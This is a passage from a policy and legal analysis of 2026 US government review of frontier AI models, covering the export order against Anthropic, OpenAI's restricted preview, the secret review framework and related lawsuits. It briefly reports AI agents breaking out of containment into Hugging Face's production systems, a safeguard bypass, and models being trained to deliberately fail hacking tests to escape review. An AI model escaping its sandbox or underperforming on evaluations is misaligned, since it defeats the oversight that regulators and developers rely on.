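That power probably does more damage to trust than a slow launch. A French bank can cope with getting GPT-5.6 two weeks after an American bank. It has a much bigger problem if it builds its fraud detection on a model that disappears one Friday evening, as Fable 5 did. Axios reported that the research firm Gartner called the June directive the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) advises businesses to review their contracts and make contingency plans for losing an American model. A company that follows this advice can keep buying American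 models, but it will want a second supplier.

The second supplier may well be Chinese. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, especially open-weight models, which no government can switch off. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to Quartz. David Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race," and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

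The restrictions gave countries and companies another reason to make changes that many were already making. RUSI lists many attempts by other countries to reduce their dependence, including a planned British model backed by defence companies and a Latin American one called Latam-GPT. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, four months before the June directive. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Chinese models also became more popular in June partly because customers wanted to spend less.

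Most allies also have too much to lose by walking away. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that "tech sovereignty" was a major theme at the June summit of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, but that the leaders knew they could not ignore the world's best models. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, in the same month as the Anthropic cut-off. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, described the allies' attitude as working with American technology where they can, and "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere sells alternatives to American models, so it has an interest in this being true, but governments did seem to be buying American models while making sure they could manage without them.

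### Official and private gatekeepers

Every staged release leaves somebody out, and must do so to give defenders a head start. Developers were staging releases long before the government took an interest. RUSI notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and shared it with selected partners. It also says one advantage of different levels of access is that developers can vet experts before giving them a version with fewer safeguards.

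The developers were not accountable to the public for their choices either. Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself and gave them a lead of about two months over the general public, nearly five times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview. Quartz notes that large business customers were among those who most often got early access. A developer has an obvious reason to favour the customers who pay it most. Officials do not share that reason, so in principle the government could choose more fairly than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

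The June order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure gives officials a defensible criterion for choosing customers. Few people would complain if a water company got a model before an advertising agency did. But the order also names secure innovation as an aim, and almost any technology company could claim to promote that, so officials who want to admit a favourite can easily find a reason in the text. The infrastructure test also does not settle the choice between two firms that both protect power stations. Officials could then count each firm's infrastructure clients, draw lots or admit both.

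Some people in the industry welcome government involvement. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that it was "actually super important" as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said it is hard to build a business around "a moving target".

A government's choice still differs from a developer's, mainly because a customer it rejects has fewer alternatives. A security firm that Anthropic turned down in April could ask OpenAI for help. On 26 June, turning to the other company was much less useful, because Lutnick had decided who could use Mythos 5, Fable 5 was offline and officials were approving OpenAI's customers. Firms could still use Google's models and older ones, but to get the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI they had to satisfy the same government.

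Officials also have power over the customers through contracts, investigations and merger decisions. A company that wants early access therefore has a reason to please the administration in matters unrelated to AI, and may do so without being asked. OpenAI can pressure its customers too, but mostly over how they use and pay for its products.

A private company may generally prefer its regular customers, but a government is supposed to have a public reason for giving one citizen something it denies another, because it acts for both. Officials are easier to hold accountable, because voters can remove a president and Congress can call a Cabinet secretary to testify, while neither can do much about how Anthropic picks its partners. But voters and legislators can only judge choices they know about.

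Under the June order, developers and officials are supposed to select partners together, so each can say that the other decided. This has already happened with GPT-5.6. Altman attributed the choice to the government in his memo, and the White House, in its denial, attributed it to OpenAI. A security firm that was left out of the preview and wanted to know why would not have known which of them to ask.

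## Whether rival developers are treated alike

If officials hold back one developer but not its rival, the first can lose business to the second. The stakes were unusually high in June 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI had both just filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and OpenAI at about $852 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*.

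The principle that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle, but any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the principle is empty until somebody says which similarities count. A security review should consider what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, who can use it and whether it is already public, but not the developer's politics or its disputes with another government department.

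American law applies a weak version of this principle to a single company. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a person can sue if officials deliberately treat them differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Almost any sensible reason counts as a rational basis, so a reported safeguard bypass would probably defeat such a claim from Anthropic. The comparison below is therefore more about fairness than about who would win in court.

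### Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The hacking ability of the Mythos line, with strong safeguards on Fable 5 | "Mythos-like", according to one anonymous source |
| Status when officials stepped in | Released three days earlier | Unreleased |
| Stated concern | A reported bypass, and the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Hacking ability, and whether every relevant agency had tested the model |
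| Instrument | An export order backed by criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Notice | A few hours of calls | Weeks of talks, though customer-by-customer approval came as a surprise |
| Customers in the meantime | None for two weeks, then more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies at first |
| Time until the public had the model | 19 days offline | 13 days after the preview opened |

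The waits were similar in length, but Anthropic was treated more harshly because it had to withdraw a product its customers were already using. OpenAI's customers were waiting for a product they had never had.

On 26 June, the Miami Herald article warned that it would look like favouritism if Washington cleared GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models stayed shut out. Instead, Fable 5 came back on 1 July, eight days before GPT-5.6's public release. OpenAI could complain that officials had been stricter with it before launch, since Anthropic had been able to release Fable 5 to everyone at once, while OpenAI could not do the same with a model of supposedly similar ability.

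Several of the differences in the table could justify different treatment. Anthropic's model was already out, so officials had to ask the company to withdraw it rather than delay it. Amodei refused, while Altman agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, which explains why only one company received an order. But a refusal justifies an order only if the original demand was reasonable, because otherwise officials are punishing the company for refusing.

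The bypass is the best justification for treating the two companies differently, if GPT-5.6 had no comparable weakness. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI can check this, because officials have not published a test of both companies' safeguards. Every model's safeguards fail sometimes, so the relevant comparison is how badly they failed and what an attacker gained.

GPT-5.5 may be a better comparison than GPT-5.6. It was already public, like Fable 5, and Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that the bypass had revealed. Officials are not known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw it. They could reasonably reply that they were worried about what else the bypass might unlock. An attacker who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards would have an older model, but one who got past Fable 5's might have something close to Mythos.

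Some of the other concerns apply to both companies. A Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal links the June directive to growing worry in Washington that insiders or foreign spies could steal models' weights. OpenAI also employs foreigners and has weights worth stealing. Yet Commerce barred Anthropic's foreign staff from their own company's models, and there is no public sign that it asked the same of OpenAI.

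Commerce appears to have treated developers more evenly later in the year. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that OpenAI's agents broke out together and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins the same summer. Neither company is known to have received an export order over these incidents, which were arguably more alarming than the bypass in June. This is some evidence that Commerce was not holding Anthropic to a special standard by then. It also makes it harder to explain the June directive by any standard Commerce was applying.

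### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Many people suspected retaliation. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models and noted that some observers connected the order to the company's designation as a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. On this theory, the administration had already punished Anthropic for its views, and the bypass gave it an excuse to do so again.

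The earlier dispute was about military use. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed it to use Claude, the company's family of models, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply goods essential to national security.

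Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

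These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the February and March measures were unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive, not merely that it could have.

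The government's own record helped Anthropic. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, which an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped the latter claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

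Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage either. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

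Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and lost two to one on 25 September. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's free-speech and due process claims.

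The difference between the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. The statute Lin considered concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she would not extend it to a supplier who argues openly about contract terms. The 2018 Act covers a similar risk from "any person", so Hegseth did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought even the broader law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

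The judges also disagreed about motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), wrote that the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract limits. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, not for its position in the private contract talks. Both accounts fit the order of events, because the refusal and the criticism came at the same time.

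At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns apply equally to OpenAI's models, so any reason to exclude Anthropic alone has to come from the contract dispute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November,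 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The motive behind the June directive

Neither ruling establishes why Commerce acted in June. Lin ruled on measures that Trump and Hegseth took in February and March, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on Hegseth's use of a procurement law. The June directive, which Lutnick signed under export law, followed a warning that came after the Pentagon had acted.

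Lin's findings are still relevant. If a president has punished a company for its opinions once, his administration is more likely to do so again. The departments were not isolated from one another either. Offices in Lutnick's Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products in early March, although Lin did not find that the department had made a final decision.

The June evidence is weaker. In February, the government punished Anthropic a day after Amodei's public refusal, and the officials who announced the punishment attacked the company's ideology. In June, the order came a day after Amazon warned about the bypass, and Lutnick's stated reason was foreign military intelligence. Officials had also been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. Lin treated that cooperation as a sign that the Pentagon's earlier fear of sabotage was not genuine. But the cooperation helps the government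 defend the June order, because it suggests that relations had improved before Commerce acted.

In both episodes, the measures went much further than the stated risk. Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on matters unrelated to defence, and his lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Lutnick cited spies from a few countries but excluded every foreigner. Officials who want to hurt a company are likely to overreach, but so are officials in a hurry.

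Courts give mixed guidance on suspicious government motives. An essay on Just Security contrasts two Supreme Court cases. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Secretary's explanation "seems to have been contrived". In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld a ban on travellers from several countries, despite Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims, because the government had a plausible security reason. The June directive resembles the census case in being an agency decision, and the travel ban case in that the government justified it on security grounds.

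Lin's test is worth applying to the June order. Would Commerce have sent OpenAI the same letter if Amazon had reported a similar bypass and Altman had refused to withdraw the model? On the public evidence, it plausibly would have. The simplest explanation for the order is that the bypass alarmed officials, who perhaps had less patience with Anthropic than they would have had with a company the administration liked. Messages between the officials on 11 and 12 June could change that assessment. Just Security suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what a developer must do about it and whether other models had similar weaknesses.

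### Large, small and open-weight developers

The White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed the voluntary framework in August. In September, a coalition of more than 25 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, warned that keeping the rules secret could entrench the largest companies. Developers that know the rules can plan their testing, staffing and launch dates around them, which gives them an advantage over those that have to guess.

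A review also costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. If preparing for one cost $2 million in staff time and computing (a hypothetical figure), that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion and 10% for one with sales of $20 million.

The usual reply is that review depends on a model's capability, and few companies can build a model capable enough to need it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework concentrates on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites three anonymous people who said that open-weight models are exempt altogether. If so, most small developers will never have to pay the $2 million, and it matters less that nobody briefed them.

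This is a good reply for a company well behind the frontier, but it does not help a small company that is catching up with a closed model. Under the June order, the NSA's director can label a model as covered whether or not the developer asks. Such a company could therefore learn shortly before launch that officials want thirty days with its model, whereas OpenAI would have planned for that months earlier.

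Large developers gain most from knowing the rules and helping to choose the first customers, but they lose from the wait itself. A review delays their launches while the rivals behind them keep working. If a rival is 90 days behind, a 30-day wait uses up a third of the leader's advantage.

| Choice | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing mainly large developers | Companies that can plan a launch around the rules | Smaller companies close to the threshold |
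| Reviewing only the most capable models | Companies behind the frontier | Leading developers, through delay |
| Exempting open-weight models | Developers and users of open models | Closed-model developers, and defenders if an open model becomes dangerous |
| Ordering one developer to withdraw a model | Its rivals | That developer and its customers |

The open-weight exemption is the hardest of these choices to defend on security grounds. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones, but an open model below the threshold would escape review anyway. The exemption therefore matters only when an open model is good enough at hacking to count as covered. Review before release would be most useful for such a model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. One may appear soon, given how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in July.

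The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish the weights of models they might otherwise have kept on their own servers. This incentive is probably small for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be giving away their main product. It could matter more to a company that earns its money elsewhere and wants to launch quickly.

There are still practical reasons for the exemption. American officials cannot make Moonshot wait, so reviewing only American open models would handicap them against Chinese ones without keeping the capability away from attackers. A small laboratory also benefits from knowing that it does not have to deal with the NSA. Officials could keep much of this benefit by narrowing the exemption to open models below the threshold and asking for early access to the rest. For now, open-weight developers cannot be sure they are exempt, because the White House has not published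 the exemption and they are relying on what three unnamed people told reporters.

### Officials with a financial interest

Officials who own shares in a developer could profit from decisions about it or its competitors. An official with a stake in OpenAI might gain from a delay to Anthropic. Even a 1% change in Anthropic's June valuation is almost $10 billion.

Federal law already makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part in a particular matter that affects his own finances or those of his spouse or minor children. A decision to hold back one company's model would clearly be such a matter. Setting the threshold for covered models might be one, because it affects a small, identifiable group of companies. But an agency can grant a waiver, some holdings are exempt, and the rule does not apply to the president or vice president. It also does not cover the hope of a job or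 an investment opportunity after leaving office, unless the official is negotiating for one.

No public evidence connects anyone's investments with the June directive or the request to OpenAI. Replacing every official who has ever invested in technology would deprive the government of people who understand it. Journalists can normally look for conflicts of interest in the public reports that senior officials file of their holdings, but here they would need to know who took part in each decision, and the government has not published those names.

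## Secret rules and the case for publishing them

Outsiders could check many suspicions of favouritism if they could read the rules. The most important rules are in the voluntary framework, a seven-page document that the White House has shown to a small group of companies but refused to publish.

### What is known about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director went over the framework with more than ten companies on 4 August, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

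Accounts differ on how finished the document was. Gao writes that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, calls the document a "current draft". But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The document's status matters legally because the government can withhold a draft more easily than a final policy.

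Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the thirty-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did.

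That definition sounds wider than the June order's, which covers only hacking ability. Officials may have extended the review beyond Trump's order, or the people at the briefing may have been describing the hacking test loosely. Anyone with the text could probably tell which in a few minutes.

The government has not disclosed the capability threshold, how it chooses trusted partners, which companies take part or what legal authority it relies on. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

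No one is known to have published or leaked the text since. In mid-September, the White House science office released 132 pages of related records, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the records except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

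### The demands for disclosure

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before the August meeting. According to Gao, they asked what standards officials used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the export controls on Anthropic. They wanted clear, open rules instead of directives that kept changing, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law. Publishing the framework would answer their question about standards, but the White House could still rewrite it at any time.

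On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI safety rules, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. Conservative-leaning groups such as the R Street Institute also signed (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, is fairly moderate. The groups accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but want its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" disclosed. Their best argument is that Congress is drafting rules for frontier models and needs to know what the executive branch already does to put any of it into law, change it or stop it.

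In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the framework with banking rules. He argues that outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation and that customers need to know their bank meets strong standards. But American regulators keep each bank's rating confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. The comparison therefore supports publishing the framework but not every test result.

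On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. FOIA requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless one of nine exemptions applies. The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". On 1 September, the group sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington.

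Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the process for granting access and the legal authority, along with similar records for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The group does not ask for the classified tests or thresholds, so even if it won completely, the public still would not know how capable a model must be to count as covered.

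The group also moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. Gold Eagle relies on legal protections for companies that share cyber information, and these were due to expire that same day unless Congress extended them. New models were also going through review in the meantime.

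Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes several people who said they needed the framework soon:

- Josh Becker, a California state senator, was considering a bill on AI standards that might overlap with it. "The Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see," he wrote.
- Griff Bohm invests in companies that check whether AI systems are safe. Investors can put a price on a burdensome rule, he said, but not on an unknowable one.
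- Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June directive. He does not know whether his competitors are trusted partners, or how to apply to become one.

Bohm would benefit financially from seeing the text, but he is an important witness because he supports submitting models to the government before release and objects only to the secrecy.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that companies accepted for Gold Eagle, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records on legal authority. The agreement appears to have superseded the injunction motion, and no ruling on that motion is publicly known. On 30 October, the cyber office answered for all four agencies and withheld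 all 30 records, totaling 60 pages. As of 6 November, there was no sign that a judge had ruled on whether the withholding was lawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

### Clues in the list of withheld records

An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit normally has to describe each one and give the legal grounds for withholding it. The government's list of these records, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, is more informative than anything officials have said publicly about the framework.

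| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

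The 28 messages help settle who chose the first customers. The government's list describes them as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access", although the White House insisted in July that companies alone decided the scope of a release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day Altman told his staff that the government would approve customers one by one. The latest is dated two weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out.

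This is good evidence that Altman described the GPT-5.6 preview correctly and that officials were still clearing customers in September. It does not show whether they ever rejected one. One of the 28 is a letter from the Commerce Department, presumably the one in which Lutnick let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again.

The government identified the draft order as the record of its legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. The draft is dated three days after Trump called off the signing of the first version, and more than two months before officials finished the framework. There may be a later analysis at the NSA or the Justice Department, which the lawsuit does not cover. If there isn't, officials seem to have written down very little about why the framework itself is lawful.

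### Test questions and the capability threshold

People who discuss "the secret framework" often mix up four kinds of information:

- the questions and tasks in the government's tests
- the level of ability at which a model becomes covered
- the procedure for reviewing models and choosing partners
- the decisions on particular models and customers, with the reasons for them.

The government's best case for secrecy concerns the test questions. A developer that wants to avoid review would prefer its model to score low. If it knew the hacking tasks in advance, it could train the model to fail them while leaving it just as good at similar tasks, and officials would then clear a dangerous model. Publication could also make a model appear more capable than it is, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet and a model might learn the published answers by accident.

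Foreign intelligence services could misuse the questions too. A realistic hacking task might contain an unpatched flaw, or show which kinds of attack the NSA finds hard to stop.

When the questions are secret, outside researchers cannot tell whether the test is any good. Jake Taylor, the founding director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, wants public, standardized testing tools. According to Protect Democracy's summary, he thinks the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs the risk of disclosure. Officials could do much of what he wants while keeping the current test secret. They could publish the method, some retired questions and the scores of older models, and write new tasks for each review.

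The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. Suppose officials announced that a model is covered if it scores 60 out of 100. A foreign spy who had never seen the test would learn almost nothing from that number. A developer could try to keep its model's score at 59, but it would need to know roughly how the model would score.

Large developers can probably estimate a secret threshold, because the June order lets them ask whether a model in development is covered. Suppose officials say that a version that solves 50 of a developer's own 100 hacking tasks is not covered, but one that solves 60 is. The developer then knows roughly how capable its next model can be without being covered, though not the government's exact threshold. A company that submits models often will learn this faster than one that has never submitted any, so secrecy is least effective against the developers most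 likely to have a covered model.

Governments have published thresholds before. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the European Union uses 10<sup>25</sup> to identify models that may pose systemic risks. These thresholds are crude because they measure computing power rather than what a model can do, but every developer could tell whether its model exceeded them.

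Officials could describe the hacking threshold in words without publishing a score, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. This would give developers fair warning and reveal little about the test. Officials would have a better reason for secrecy if they had based the threshold on the weaknesses of particular American networks, because even a general description might then help an attacker. They could give that reason publicly without naming the networks.

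### The procedure

Security reasons for hiding the procedure are much harder to find. A developer cannot train its model to defeat a rule about which office to contact, and a spy can't do much with a list of the steps for becoming a trusted partner or the name of the official who settles disagreements. Officials could black out the few sentences that could be sensitive, such as those on how developers must store a model during the review.

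The government has published a procedure of this kind before. In November 2017, Trump's first administration released the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for software flaws. The charter names the agencies that take part, lists the factors they weigh and explains what happens when they disagree. Most individual decisions stay secret. Software flaws are at least as sensitive a subject as AI model review, and the NSA has continued to gather intelligence since the charter was published.

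Keeping the procedure secret also does the most damage. State legislators cannot avoid passing laws that conflict with it, customers cannot apply for access, and Congress cannot tell whether officials are following it. Officials could have met much of the coalition's demand by publishing only the procedure, without any test questions or scores.

The administration has not explained in any detail why it will not publish the rules. In August, a White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone", Axios reported. The government does not publish most of its unclassified documents, but few of them affect which companies get to use the newest AI models.

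### Decisions about models and customers

Decisions about particular models and customers can be dangerous to publish at first but safer later. If officials hold back a model because testers got past its safeguards, attackers could learn from an immediate explanation how to do the same. Publishing a summary is much safer once the developer has fixed the problem.

OpenAI did something similar after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It published a 37-page technical report about six weeks later, on the same day that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Protect Democracy argues that researchers now have detailed public accounts of the incident but no way to know whether the government tests for that kind of failure. The reports show that people can publish a useful account of a serious security failure within weeks, although comparing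 OpenAI with the government is slightly unfair, since OpenAI was reporting on its own systems and could decide what was safe to release.

Publishing the names of trusted partners raises two concerns. An attacker who wants to use an unreleased model might break into a company that has it, and a developer may not want competitors to see its customer list. The first concern mostly disappears once the model is generally available. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, so by the end of October a list of the companies that had used it in June would have given an attacker very little help.

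The commercial concern lasts longer, and it is reasonable. But some customers are happy for people to know they had early access, and Microsoft and Cisco are publicly known to be partners in Anthropic's Glasswing. Officials could ask each company for permission to publish its name. For companies that refuse, they could release totals, such as how many hospitals, banks and security firms applied and how many got early access. Totals would not prove that every choice was fair, but they would make it harder to hide a list with many political donors and few water utilities.

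When officials refuse to let a company release a model, the company needs to know why, even if nobody else ever sees the reasons. A court may have to decide how much secret evidence the government can use against the company.

### The exemptions the government is using

An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to describe how much of each document was exempt and where the exempt parts were. The cyber office replied that it could not reasonably release any part of the 60 pages.

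**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. The office told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument may succeed, because judges rarely overrule officials on such matters. But it is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified, and with the June order, which classified only the benchmarking. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or part of the text may be classified. Officials may also have classified it after the request arrived. Classification rules allow this if a senior official takes responsibility, but they forbid classifying something to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment.

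**Exemption 3** protects information that another statute keeps secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers technical warnings and defensive measures that companies share with officials. That would easily include a developer's report of an unrepaired flaw, but it does not seem to include a procedure that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information that the government got from someone else. The government says it derived the partner names from customer lists that developers submitted. This is a good argument for withholding many of the names, but it is less convincing for any message in which officials explain their own decision, because the explanation did not come from the developer.

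**Exemption 5** protects internal advice and probably covers most of the draft executive order and the lawyers' comments on it. Whether it covers the framework is less clear, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies can protect the discussion leading up to a decision but generally must disclose the policy they adopt. Officials also showed the framework to companies with their own interests in it, which makes it look less like internal advice.

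The government's stronger claim under the same exemption rests on the privilege for communications with the president and his close advisers. Unlike the protection for ordinary internal discussion, this privilege can cover the whole of a final document. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge of the same district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely within the government. The judge objected to governing by "secret law". That ruling does not bind other judges, but the White House went further with the framework by sharing it with private companies.

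None of these exemptions exists simply to stop people from getting around a rule. Agencies used to withhold material that could help people do so under Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Officials who worry that developers will train models just to pass the test therefore need another ground for withholding material, usually classification. They have one for the test questions, but the lawsuit does not seek those.

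### The government's best reply

The administration's best argument for secrecy is that developers hand over valuable secrets though no law requires it. If officials published what they learned, the next developer might withhold its model, and the government would lose its early warning. This is a serious reason to protect test results, technical details and customer lists. It has little to do with the review procedure, which contains no developer's secrets as far as anyone knows. OpenAI and Anthropic asked in June for a codified process, so they would be unlikely to stop cooperating because officials published one.

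Officials could add that the framework is new and will need changes, and that publishing it would make people treat a voluntary arrangement as a fixed standard. This concern has some merit, because voluntary frameworks can create market pressure. But NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, has published voluntary frameworks for both cybersecurity and AI risk, and it revised the cybersecurity one in 2024 without much trouble. Readers could see from a version number and a date that the text could change.

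Harmless details could also become dangerous in combination. Someone who knew which agencies took part, how long each test lasted and what equipment it needed might be able to guess what the government was looking for. Judges take this argument seriously in intelligence cases, and outsiders cannot rule it out without reading the framework. But a judge could read it, because FOIA allows courts to inspect withheld records in private. The framework is seven pages long, and if the dangerous details take up only a page or two, the judge could order the government to release the rest.

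## Notice, reasons, a hearing and free speech

Publishing the framework would tell developers the rules in advance. If officials block a model, its developer also needs to know their reasons and have a chance to respond. The Constitution sometimes guarantees this through due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away liberty or property. It also restricts the government's power to stop speech before anyone has heard it, which would matter a great deal if a model counts as speech.

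Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models, but has asked that it do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Frazier, 2026, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*).

### Who has a protected interest

A company's property includes its contracts, so the June directive plausibly took property from Anthropic. The company had a finished product and paying customers, and it could not obey the order without cutting off all those customers.

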